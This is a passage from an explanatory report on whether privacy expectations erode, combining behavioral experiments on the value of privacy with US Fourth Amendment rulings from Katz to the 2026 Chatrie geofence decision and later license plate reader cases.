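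The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it offers evidence against indifference. In the group with no penalty, 93 people decided at once, and 30 of them gave up $2 to keep their name and favorite drink off a website. The information was harmless, and Cofone had told participants that the website would publish nothing else about them. People who placed no value on privacy would have taken the $7.

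If uncertainty drives disclosure, better information should change what people do, but the evidence conflicts. In an experiment described by Acquisti and colleagues, online shoppers paid somewhat more to buy from stores with better privacy protection, but only when the privacy information was prominent. Athey and colleagues found that telling MIT students more about the trade-offs did not stop them from going against their stated preferences. Cofone (2023), in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, cites evidence that simpler language in privacy policies neither helps people understand them nor leads them to choose differently.

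These results may be compatible. A shopper who sees two stores side by side, one clearly more private than the other, can act on the comparison without knowing how likely a data breach is. If she is given a description of the trade-offs instead, she has to estimate that risk herself, and often nobody can tell her what it is.

### Starting from privacy or from exposure

The price people put on privacy also depends on whether they think they already have it. Acquisti and colleagues ran a field experiment with two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and a $12 one whose use others could trace to the holder. Some people started with the anonymous card and others with the traceable one, and everyone could exchange their card for the other. Both groups therefore had the same two options, and anonymity cost $2 in either case.

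About half of those who began with the anonymous card kept it. They were five times as likely to choose anonymity as people who began with the traceable card, which implies that only about one in ten people in the second group gave up $2 to switch. Other groups simply chose between the two cards. Cofone reports that 42 percent of people chose the anonymous card when it was listed first and 27 percent when it was listed second.

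Depending on how the offer was set up, a researcher could thus report that half, 42 percent, 27 percent or a tenth of people consider anonymity worth $2. The amount people would pay for privacy and the amount they would accept to give it up cannot both be its true value. Acquisti and colleagues write that earlier studies measured one or the other without distinguishing them. The results of those studies ranged from a few cents for protection from telemarketers to more than $40 for protection from errors and misuse of personal data on websites.

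People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the most common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses extra weight. The gap is unusually wide for privacy. Cofone reports that people wanted 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for other goods. A survey on targeted advertising found the same pattern, with most people in one group unwilling to pay a dollar to avoid it and most in another unwilling to accept a dollar to allow it.

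Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing, suggested another reason to Acquisti and colleagues. Sellers may ask for a high price to show that "their dignity is not for sale", and buyers may offer a low one because they refuse to accept that they are entitled to only a middling level of privacy. On this reading, someone may refuse to pay for privacy because paying would concede that it was not already hers. Her low offer would then reflect a strict normative expectation, the opposite of what revealed preference implies.

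A change in defaults can therefore make people appear to value privacy less than they used to. Suppose a payment company has 1,000 customers who behave like the people in the gift card experiment. All of them start with an anonymous account and can give up anonymity for a $2 credit. Half keep it, so 500 accounts are anonymous. The company then changes its sign-up page. Of the next 1,000 customers, 200 start with an anonymous account and 800 start with a traceable one, which they can pay $2 to make anonymous. Half of the 200 keep their anonymity and a tenth of the 800 buy it, for a total of 100 + 80 = 180 anonymous accounts. The share has dropped from 50 to 18 percent, although the second group cares about privacy as much as the first.

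If more services collect data by default, more people will give up data even if their standards stay the same. An analyst who uses behavior to trace normalization without adjusting for the change in defaults will mistake its effect for a change in values.

The experiment also suggests how privacy standards might fall. Acquisti and colleagues describe a possible "vicious (or virtuous) circle" in which people who feel they have less privacy value it less and accept money for their data more readily, which may make them feel they have even less privacy. This resembles Pauly's shifting baseline, with each person's current level of privacy as the baseline for the next decision. But the experiment showed only the first half of the circle, that the starting point affects a choice. It did not follow participants to see whether giving up anonymity once made them readier to give it up again. The circle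 could also work in reverse, so that a law making anonymity the default would raise the value people place on it.

### Disclosure over time

A better test of normalization would follow the same people to see whether they disclose more over time. In *A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior*, Boyd (2011) asked a panel of about 150 Canadians the same questions about social networking sites four times between April 2009 and December 2010, and 133 to 139 people responded each time.

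The panel's concern about privacy, distrust of the sites and perceived risk of disclosure all rose, while the amount of personal information people said they disclosed fell. Each change was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. By the last survey, concern was so near the top of the scale that Boyd thought it could hardly rise further. Over the same period, according to the executive whom Acquisti and colleagues mention, less privacy was becoming the norm.

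Boyd then interviewed six respondents, some from the panel and some Americans who had answered the same surveys. Several said they had become warier as they got to know the sites, whereas mere exposure predicts that they would become more comfortable. They had seen friends post things they would never post themselves, and they disliked targeted advertising. One Canadian had sharply reduced their activity on the sites after learning that the sites were selling personal data.

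Nobody had stopped using the social networking sites, but they shared less, gave false information and accepted fewer friend requests. A company that counted only accounts would have missed these changes, and one that counted completed profiles would have included the false ones.

The panel was small and well educated, and it covered less than two years early in the history of social media. Participants also reported their own behavior, and the Berlin experiment showed that such reports can be wrong. Still, concern and reported disclosure moved in opposite directions in the study, as expected if people act on their concerns.

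In the months after Edward Snowden's leaks, few people started using privacy software or kept reading about privacy, as Preibusch's data showed, but some seem to have avoided sensitive subjects. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) cites one study that found a decline in privacy-sensitive search terms on Google and another that found fewer views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism. These declines suggest that some people minded being watched. Searching less requires no technical skill, and it would not show up in a count of people who had installed Tor.

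### Resignation and consent

People may also give data away because they see no way to keep it private. Norberg and colleagues wrote in 2007, in a passage Cofone quotes, that consumers increasingly felt they had "no place to hide". If they were right, disclosure may show resignation rather than indifference.

Making an informed choice about every service would take an impractical amount of time. Cofone cites a study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, who calculated that reading the privacy policy of every website and app an average person used in a year would take 244 hours, or about six working weeks. Even someone who read them all could usually only accept the terms or go without the service. Clicking "I agree" under these conditions is weak evidence that a person approves of the terms.

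The fullest account of resignation in people's own words comes from Britain, where Dencik and Cable held ten focus groups between February and August 2015 with 52 people of different ages, incomes and ethnic backgrounds. They did not say beforehand that the subject was surveillance, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Few participants knew much about the Snowden leaks, and some confused Snowden with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange. Many were uneasy after hearing a summary of the leaks, and people in every group felt they had little control over their data and little power to change anything. One young man said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

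Dencik and Cable conclude that the public response was resignation rather than consent. They call this "surveillance realism", after the writer Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that capitalism is the only viable system and that people can no longer imagine an alternative. In their account, people are uneasy about data collection but also treat it as normal, which makes it harder for them to imagine society working any other way.

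Resignation was common in these focus groups, but some participants responded differently. Many thought surveillance was justified to prevent terrorism and crime, so they approved of at least its purpose. A London participant said that people who live in a city hardly notice the cameras they walk past, which is closer to habituation. Some young Muslims were afraid of how the authorities might interpret what they did online, and one had been scared to search for news about ISIS. Dencik and Cable did not choose the participants to be statistically representative, so the groups cannot show how common each response was in Britain.

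Dencik and Cable also interviewed people from eleven activist organizations and campaigns, covering causes such as the environment, workers' rights and opposition to war. Most were not surprised by the leaks, because they had long assumed that the state could watch them. One interviewee expected nothing to be private and called this "a really bad and sad state of affairs." Such people had almost stopped expecting privacy but still believed they should have it.

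Even so, expecting surveillance affected what the activists did. Some avoided discussing certain plans online and met in person instead. Others saw no reason to encrypt their messages because they had nothing to hide, or because they thought secrecy would conflict with being open to new members. Dencik and Cable worry that such calculations discourage radical politics, since people expect the state to watch them more closely the further they stray from the mainstream. If so, resignation does harm even if nobody's standards change.

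Research in the United States has produced similar findings. Dencik and Cable cite a 2015 study by Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper that found widespread resignation among the public. Draper and Turow have since argued that companies contribute to this resignation. A commentary carried by the American newspaper publisher CNHI summarizes their work as showing that options for limiting data collection are often confusing and inconvenient by design, and can leave users too discouraged to use them.

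The commentary describes a related condition, "data disaffection", in which people deliberately numb themselves to data collection because thinking about it makes them anxious. It argues that this numbness is different from not caring, so the privacy paradox is "hardly a contradiction at all". It adds that talk of "the end of privacy" makes the loss seem inevitable and so helps bring it about. That claim fits the experiments in which people came to think better of outcomes that seemed certain, although those experiments did not concern privacy.

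In Pew's 2023 survey, as reported by CNHI, 81 percent of American adults were concerned about how companies use their data, and 61 percent were skeptical that anything they did would make much difference. If both figures describe the same adults, at least 42 percent were both concerned and resigned. The true share is probably higher, because the overlap would be that small only if every unconcerned person were a skeptic.

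However, resignation may not be growing, since fewer Americans told Pew in 2023 than in 2019 that they lacked control over the data companies collect.

A more direct test is whether people protect themselves less from surveillance they accept more. In *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, Liu, Lee and Yao surveyed 356 American internet users about being watched by the government, by companies and by other people. Respondents' acceptance of surveillance by institutions differed from their acceptance of surveillance by other people, but they reported protecting themselves to about the same degree in all three cases. If self-protection measured acceptance, it should have differed too. The survey was exploratory and relied on self-reports, so it can't show why self-protection didn't differ.

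Liu, Lee and Yao also found that conservatives accepted surveillance less than liberals did, particularly surveillance by the government. Conservatives who were more concerned about privacy were less accepting of both government and corporate surveillance, but liberals' concern had little to do with their acceptance. The researchers submitted the study in May 2023, when a Democrat was president, so the gap between conservatives and liberals may partly reflect who was in power, as the partisan gap did in the polls on government surveillance.

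We would expect people who are resigned to data collection, unlike those who consent to it, to refuse when refusing is easy. Some members of the British focus groups said they would use more private technology if they understood it better. In Berlin, where shoppers could withhold their home address with one click, 107 of the 171 did so, including most of those who later answered nearly all of Luci's other questions.

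## How courts tie privacy rights to the technology in common use

Researchers disagree about whether people who hand over personal data still care who sees it. American judges face a similar question in criminal cases when the police get someone's bank records or phone location from a company. They must decide whether that person can still object after sharing the information with the company. Over the past fifty years, their answers have depended heavily on which technologies most people were using.

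### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It restricts the government, not private companies, so a shop that films its customers can't violate it.

A judge first decides whether the police conducted a "search." If they did not, the Fourth Amendment does not limit them, and officers may do the same thing to anyone without a reason, unless a statute forbids it. If they did, the search must be reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means that officers need a warrant. Emergencies are the main exception. A magistrate may issue a warrant only after finding probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what officers may search. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, though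 usually not if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective.

For a long time, judges mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on private property, so the Supreme Court decided in Olmstead v. United States (1928) that tapping phone lines outside suspects' homes was not a search. It abandoned that approach in Katz v. United States (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth from which Charles Katz placed illegal bets. They never entered the booth and recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, but the Court ruled that they had searched him because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places".

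Later courts took their test from a separate opinion in Katz by Justice John Marshall Harlan, who asked two questions:

1. Did the person actually expect privacy?
2. Is that expectation one that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable?

Katz had shut the door of the phone booth, so he expected that nobody would overhear him, and the Court thought any caller was entitled to expect the same. A person who expects privacy and is entitled to do so has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and police who intrude on it are conducting a search.

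Harlan's second question could be about the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's latest ruling on the test, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that "nobody knows" which. He thought judges were the wrong people to answer either version, since they can't measure public opinion and have no business imposing their own values.

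If a "reasonable expectation of privacy" means what people actually expect, each new kind of surveillance weakens the right as soon as people learn of it, a problem critics call circularity. If it means what people should be able to expect, the spread of a practice should not affect the right. The Supreme Court has never chosen between these meanings, and its rulings on technology draw on both.

### Using a bank or a telephone

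In United States v. Miller (1976), the government obtained canceled checks and deposit slips from the banks of a man suspected of running an illegal whiskey business. The Court ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records. It reasoned that he had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the banks would pass it on.

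Three years later, in Smith v. Maryland, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home telephone. The phone company recorded the numbers at the request of the police, who suspected him of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. The Court argued that telephone users know the company keeps track of numbers, since long-distance calls appear on their bills.

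These two cases established the third-party doctrine, the rule that information handed voluntarily to a third party loses Fourth Amendment protection. In Smith, the Court reasoned that telephone users could foresee that the company would see the numbers they dialed, so they had no claim against the police seeing them too.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in Smith that people do not freely accept a risk when they can avoid it only by giving up the telephone, which many needed for work and private life. Researchers who study resignation now make much the same point about privacy policies. Congress restricted government access to bank records in 1978 and to dialed numbers in 1986, but neither law generally required a warrant based on probable cause.

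### Watching with tools that others already use

Miller had used the banks himself, and Smith the telephone. When the police watch someone with a tool, the Court has also given weight to how widely other people use it.

In California v. Ciraolo (1986), the police had a tip that a man in Santa Clara was growing marijuana in his backyard, behind a six-foot fence and a ten-foot fence. Officers hired a private plane, flew over at 1,000 feet and saw the plants with the naked eye. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search. It reasoned that private and commercial flights were routine, and that any passenger who glanced down could have seen what the officers saw. The fences showed that the owner expected privacy, but the Court did not consider his expectation reasonable.

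Justice Lewis Powell replied in dissent that airline passengers get at most a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of a yard, while the police were looking for one man's plants. Being glimpsed by ordinary travelers is different from being inspected by an officer who charters a plane for that purpose. The majority treated the two as equivalent because both involved the same kind of aircraft.

The Court reached the opposite result in Kyllo v. United States (2001). Federal agents suspected a man of growing marijuana indoors under strong lamps, so they pointed a thermal imager, which detects heat, at his house from a car. The scan took a few minutes and showed that part of the house was unusually warm. Another five-to-four majority ruled that this was a search, because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going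 in.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called the public-use condition "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. The majority answered that Ciraolo had already made routine use relevant, and it saw no need to reconsider the point because thermal imaging was plainly not routine.

Thermal cameras were not in general public use when the Supreme Court decided Kyllo v. United States in 2001. One that plugs into a phone now costs a few hundred dollars. If the public-use condition decided cases by itself, the protection that Kyllo gave could disappear as more people bought these cameras, even if no homeowner agreed to give it up. But the majority also stressed the special status of the home and said it meant to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. The Court has not yet had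 to decide which ground would prevail if thermal cameras became as common as binoculars.

### Alito's warning about changing expectations

In United States v. Jones (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep and followed a suspected drug dealer's movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. A majority relied on the old ground that officers had trespassed on his property by attaching the device. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy.

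In one of those opinions, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Harlan's test assumes people have stable expectations, but "technology can change those expectations." Some people might think convenience or security is worth a loss of privacy, while others might dislike the loss but "eventually reconcile themselves to this development as inevitable." Under a test based on expectations, both groups would lose legal protection. Alito thought legislatures might be better placed than courts to deal with rapid change.

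Alito nevertheless based privacy expectations on what the police could do before computers, rather than on what drivers in 2012 had got used to. Following a car for weeks had taken a team of officers and perhaps an aircraft, so the police rarely did it, and he wrote that society had expected that they would not and mostly could not. That expectation was a prediction about police resources, which GPS had made false, but Alito still treated it as protected. Otherwise, the police could have tracked everyone for a month as soon as they had a cheap way to do it.

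### How common use came to strengthen protection

Cell phones were more common than home thermal imaging and much more revealing than a bank statement. In Riley v. California (2014), officers had looked through the phone of a man they had arrested. Police may normally search what an arrested person is carrying, including a wallet or a handbag, without a warrant. The Court ruled unanimously that they need a warrant to search a phone because it holds a vast amount of personal information. Researchers later used the publicity around this decision to study whether a ruling can change the public's expectations of privacy.

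The justices in Riley remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for a feature of human anatomy. Under the logic of Ciraolo, such widespread use might have weakened the owner's privacy claim, but in Riley it strengthened that claim because almost everyone had become exposed to the same search.

Carpenter v. United States (2018) applied similar reasoning to records that a company holds. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. His wireless carriers had collected the records for their own purposes, so under Smith the Fourth Amendment should not have protected them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, declined to extend the third-party doctrine to the records. He reasoned that they were far more revealing than a list of dialed numbers, because they traced a person's movements into homes,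 doctors' offices and political headquarters. He also found that people do not meaningfully choose to share them, because a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society" and creates the records automatically.

Justice Marshall had made the second argument about landline telephones in his 1979 dissent in Smith v. Maryland. Carpenter did not overrule Smith, so the police could still obtain dialed numbers without a warrant but needed one for a week or more of cell tower records. The majority did not decide whether they needed a warrant for a shorter period.

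### Chatrie: location records, even for two hours

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police could not identify him, but he had appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. This one ordered Google to report the phones within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.

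Google could answer because its Location History feature, which more than 500 million users had turned on, logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. Officers picked nine of them, received two hours of their movements inside and outside the circle, and then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Such requests had become common. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

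On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled that the police had searched Chatrie when they obtained his location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared Location History with the tower records in Carpenter. Tower records had placed Carpenter's phone within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History recorded a phone's location an average of 720 times a day and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users also used it as a kind of journal, to recall a restaurant or a holiday, which made it more like their own email than a phone company's technical log.

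The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that two hours is enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also denied that surveillance must last a certain time before protection begins. A brief wiretap is still a search, and so is an officer's glimpse of a hallway through a front door he has barely opened. With Location History, the police can also choose any two hours from a complete record after the fact, so asking for a short period makes their work easier without limiting what they can see.

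The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy voluntarily. It said that a phone may be indispensable, but Location History is optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, and had told those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompts did not mention how often or how precisely Google would record users' locations, or that the police might obtain those records.

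Kagan then argued against making privacy rights depend on how many people use a feature. At oral argument, the government's lawyer had said that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of account holders had enabled the feature. Kagan asked where the line would fall, and whether people would lose their rights if a popular feature became less popular. She also asked whether only one age group would have protection if nearly everyone in it used a feature and few others did. She pointed out that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, including sending an email or saving a photograph. She concluded that users do not give up protection by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

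This means the right does not depend on any particular percentage, but it still depends on a sense of what is ordinary. The opinion cites a survey in which 91 percent of Americans owned a smartphone, up from 56 percent in 2013. Someone who shares data through a device that few people own cannot be sure that judges would consider this ordinary.

### How the justices divided

The vote was 6 to 3, but Kagan's reasoning had only five votes, hers and those of Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would drop Harlan's test. He regards Location History as Chatrie's property, one of the "effects" that the amendment names. Google's terms called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch argued that a person who leaves data with Google still owns it, just as a person who gives car keys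 to a valet still owns the car.

A right grounded in property would not shrink as people came to expect surveillance, which makes this approach attractive to anyone worried about normalization. But Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) argues that strict property rules would probably not protect web browsing records, medical and biometric data, or information about who contacted whom.

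Alito wrote the main dissent. He said that the Court should not have taken the case, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith and Chatrie would almost certainly stay convicted whatever the justices decided. Clarence Thomas joined only this part. Alito also thought that there had been no search, because Chatrie had knowingly traded his location for a service, as Miller had with his bank, and a two-hour record centered on a credit union was nothing like the log in Carpenter. Amy Coney Barrett agreed. Six justices found a search, two found none, and Thomas did not endorse either view in this case.

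The dissent is strongest on where protection stops. Alito wrote that bank cards are also hard to live without, and that their records can reveal a person's religion, politics and visits to a psychiatrist. Yet Miller remains the law, so the police need no warrant under the Fourth Amendment to get those records. Alito also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and found no answer in Kagan's opinion. Gorsuch made a similar point from the other side, asking whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people do on a smartphone.

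The Court left the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. That court must consider whether each of the three stages had probable cause and a specific enough description. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages failed, because the warrant let officers decide whose movements and names to demand next. The officers at first wanted fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed their request because Google insisted.

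The ruling's practical effect may be minimal, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, because Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. However, other companies still hold similar records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. It also notes that it is still unclear whether the police can write a valid geofence warrant, or whether they may ask Google for everyone who typed a certain search term.

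### Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment

The rulings from Miller to Chatrie have strengthened privacy protection in some cases and weakened it in others, and a theory by Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, offers an explanation. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Kerr argued that judges try to maintain a rough balance between police power and privacy. They strengthen protection when a new tool makes it much easier for the government to gather evidence, and weaken it when a new tool makes crime much easier to hide.

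The theory partly explains even Smith. A man who wanted to threaten someone or talk to an accomplice once had to go out, where neighbors and police could see him. The telephone let him do it from indoors. If the law had also protected the numbers he dialed, criminals would have gained a new advantage.

If Kerr is right, legal protection should not erode just because people get used to surveillance. Judges would compare each new tool with an earlier state of affairs, and Schneier and Raghavan call for the same kind of fixed baseline for privacy in general. The table applies the theory to the main cases, though Kerr might classify some of them differently.

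| Case | What changed | Adjustment the theory predicts | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz (1967) | Agents could overhear calls without entering | More protection | Search |
| Miller (1976) | Banks kept copies of customers' checks | More protection | No search |
| Smith (1979) | People could deal with others without going out | Less protection | No search |
| Ciraolo (1986) | Police could look over fences from the air | More protection | No search |
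| Kyllo (2001) | Police could detect heat through walls | More protection | Search |
| Jones (2012) | Police could cheaply follow a car for weeks | More protection | Search |
| Riley (2014) | People carried their private records with them | More protection | Warrant required |
| Carpenter (2018) | Police could reconstruct past movements | More protection | Search |
| Chatrie (2026) | Police could find everyone who had been at a place | More protection | Search |

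Seven of the nine rulings fit. Miller fits especially badly, because a 1970 act of Congress made banks keep these records partly so that investigators could use them. The government's power had grown, and the Court did nothing to offset it. Ciraolo also fits badly, unless one thinks that an officer could always have looked over the fence from a hill or the top of a truck.

The theory's main weakness as an explanation is that its defenders can usually make such a move. The result depends on which earlier balance a judge chooses and how much a new tool seems to upset it. In Kyllo, the Court looked back to the adoption of the Fourth Amendment. The comparison in Jones and Carpenter was with police work shortly before the digital age, when officers already had cars, radios and aircraft. A judge who always compared a new tool with the one just before it would approve a long series of small steps,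 much as each generation of Pauly's fisheries scientists accepted smaller stocks as normal.

Both exceptions also involved something familiar, since people used banks every day and planes were a common sight. The Court strengthened protection against unusual tools such as thermal imagers, but not against unusual uses of ordinary tools. Phones are the main exception to this pattern because, although they were familiar too, the suspect had to carry one.

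Kerr himself called Chatrie "a surprising opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. He said the home has traditionally had the strongest Fourth Amendment protection, but people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones. The theory predicted the direction of the ruling, but it is less useful for predicting how far judges will go.

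### Eighteen months of cameras outside a home

Cameras are a harder test because they are both familiar and able to replace many officers. In United States v. Tuggle (2021), federal agents investigating a methamphetamine ring had mounted three cameras on utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house in Mattoon, Illinois, without seeking a warrant. The cameras recorded his driveway and the front of his home around the clock for about 18 months, and agents could zoom in from their office.

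The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit found no search. Following Kyllo and Ciraolo, it reasoned that cameras had long been in general public use, and that these stood on public property and filmed only what any passerby could see. Tuggle had put up no fence. He argued that 18 months of footage added up to much more than any glimpse. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory, because many harmless pieces can form a revealing picture. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had never clearly adopted the theory, and declined to do so themselves. They distinguished Carpenter because the cameras showed one place from the day of installation onward, whereas tower records had shown a person's past movements everywhere.

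Under Kerr's theory, this looks like a failure to adjust. Agents could have watched a house for a day or a week in 1980, but no police force would have kept officers outside it day and night for a year and a half. Watching a house for that long had since become far cheaper, as following a car had before Jones. The judges said they were uneasy about where such surveillance might lead, but held that existing precedent allowed it.

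Tuggle shows how the spread of a technology can reduce privacy protection without anyone's consent. Homeowners bought cameras for their doors and shops bought them for their aisles, and these purchases helped make it lawful for agents to film Tuggle's house. Whether the buyers would have approved of that use was not part of the test.

Not all courts have agreed with Tuggle. Colorado's supreme court ruled in 2021 that more than three months of continuous video of a fenced yard was a search. In 2022, the six judges of the federal appeals court in Boston split evenly on whether eight months of footage of the front of a home was a search. Chatrie weakens Tuggle to the extent that the Seventh Circuit relied on the public's use of cameras, because Kagan refused to make rights depend on how many people use a product. But a court could still follow Tuggle by reasoning that a fixed camera records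 one place, which the police had to choose in advance, and does not follow people indoors.

### License plate readers since Chatrie

A network of license plate readers reveals more about a person's movements than a pole camera but less than a phone. Each reader watches one stretch of public road, but together they can show where a car has been over weeks and in several states. Before Chatrie, courts had consistently allowed police to search these records without a warrant, according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). They relied partly on United States v. Knotts (1983), in which officers had put a radio beeper in a container to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court decided that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in where he goes, but added that different principles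 might apply if technology ever made dragnet surveillance possible.

In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr reported the first ruling he knew of after Chatrie. A federal court in California decided in September that there had been no Fourth Amendment search in a case named Riley, which is unrelated to the Riley case about arrests. Officers investigating two kidnappings had searched two cities' Flock cameras and got four photographs of the suspect's cars from each city. The judge thought the photographs could not reveal the suspect's associations or let police reconstruct his full route, so they were far from the near-perfect surveillance of Carpenter and Chatrie.

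On October 1, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court in northern Oklahoma decided the other way. A sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. Because it had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database, which showed more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. He then stopped the car, questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill ruled that he had needed a warrant to search the database, and she excluded the drugs from evidence. She did not accept that driving on public roads removed the need for a warrant, since phones also travel in public, where others can see their owners.

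Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while the tower records in Carpenter logged the defendant's phone about 101 times a day. Hill acknowledged that Flock reveals less than a phone does. But Chatrie's two hours of data contained only about sixty points, one every two minutes, and the Supreme Court found that sufficient. Both courts were concerned that the police had a stored record of everyone and could search it at will. Hill called this "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and wrote that society already accepts freedom from it as a reasonable expectation. Recent polls on plate readers give her some support, although people who dislike the cameras may still expect to be tracked.

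In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), law professor Matthew Tokson concluded on November 10 that recent federal and state cases indicated that license plate readers were unconstitutional. Two weeks later, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis held that the database provides "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and keeps little information, and only when a driver happens to pass a camera. Hill had worried that the network could grow until it missed nothing, but Lewis replied that a court must rule on the current facts without speculating about Flock's future capabilities.

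His approach is ordinary for a trial judge, but it has a drawback if the network grows gradually. Each new judge will face slightly more cameras than the last and a longer list of rulings that allowed them. By the time the system can track nearly every trip, drivers may have known about it for twenty years, and a court that follows Tuggle could count that knowledge against their privacy claims.

In a lecture that accompanies Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Kerr argues that judges have two coherent choices. They can treat the use of Flock cameras as always a search or, on public roads, as never one. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police could stay just below the limit. A rule against combining records from different cameras would be hard to apply. The California and Oklahoma decisions are compatible if the amount of data matters, since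 eight photographs are much less than a month of sightings. Chatrie makes that reading difficult because Kagan rejected a similar threshold for phone records.

None of these trial court rulings binds other courts. Flock has said it expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision, which it describes as contrary to the great weight of authority. The Institute for Justice's challenge to the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, is also on appeal, after a judge there found that plate readers at fixed points do not capture all of a driver's movements. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, heard arguments about plate readers on July 29 and had not ruled by mid-September.

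## Whether law and public expectations lower each other

If judges compare each new surveillance tool with what people already live with, and people get used to whatever judges allow, privacy could shrink for decades without anyone deciding to give it up. Legal scholars have described how this might happen, and two of them have tested part of it.

### The theory of privacy nicks

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan give the fullest account in *Privacy Nicks*. They contrast nicks with what they call chops. A nick lets others know slightly more about people but poses little immediate risk, as when a grocery store recognizes its customers' faces. A chop poses a significant and immediate risk, as when someone uses a face-search website to stalk a stranger. Their argument runs as follows:

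1. Much new surveillance arrives as nicks.
2. Lawmakers and judges act against some chops but almost completely ignore nicks.
3. People get used to nicks, and their expectations of privacy fall.
4. Lawmakers and judges set limits according to what people expect, so the limits loosen.
5. The next chop meets less resistance and becomes the new starting point for further nicks.

They conclude that Americans are "on track to tolerate everything".

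Small losses of privacy keep occurring because surveillance takes less and less effort. For most of history, that effort protected people where no law did. A stranger could not name every face in a crowd, for example, because human memory is limited. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such protections latent structural constraints. They result from the state of technology rather than from legislation, so policymakers used to examining written rules tend not to notice when they disappear.

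Small privacy intrusions escape legal control because courts usually ask whether someone has suffered a recognized harm, readily accept consent as a justification, and look at one act at a time. When a doorbell camera films the street, for example, no passerby can show an injury, the owner has agreed to the terms, and a judge in a dispute over that camera would have little reason to consider the thousands of others in the city.

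Judges have since acted against some small intrusions. In Chatrie, the Supreme Court held that taking even two hours of phone location data was a search. The ruling suggests that Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan overstated their claim that current law made it impossible for judges to restore the balance between police power and privacy in the way Kerr describes. But the decision restrains only the government, and many of the small intrusions their article describes come from companies.

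Their account of how people respond is more doubtful. They wrote that license plate readers, despite some resistance, were on pace to spread as security cameras had. By September 2026, opponents outnumbered supporters in three of four recent national polls. The backlash may be temporary, but if every reversal counts as temporary, no evidence could count against the theory.

### How small steps add up

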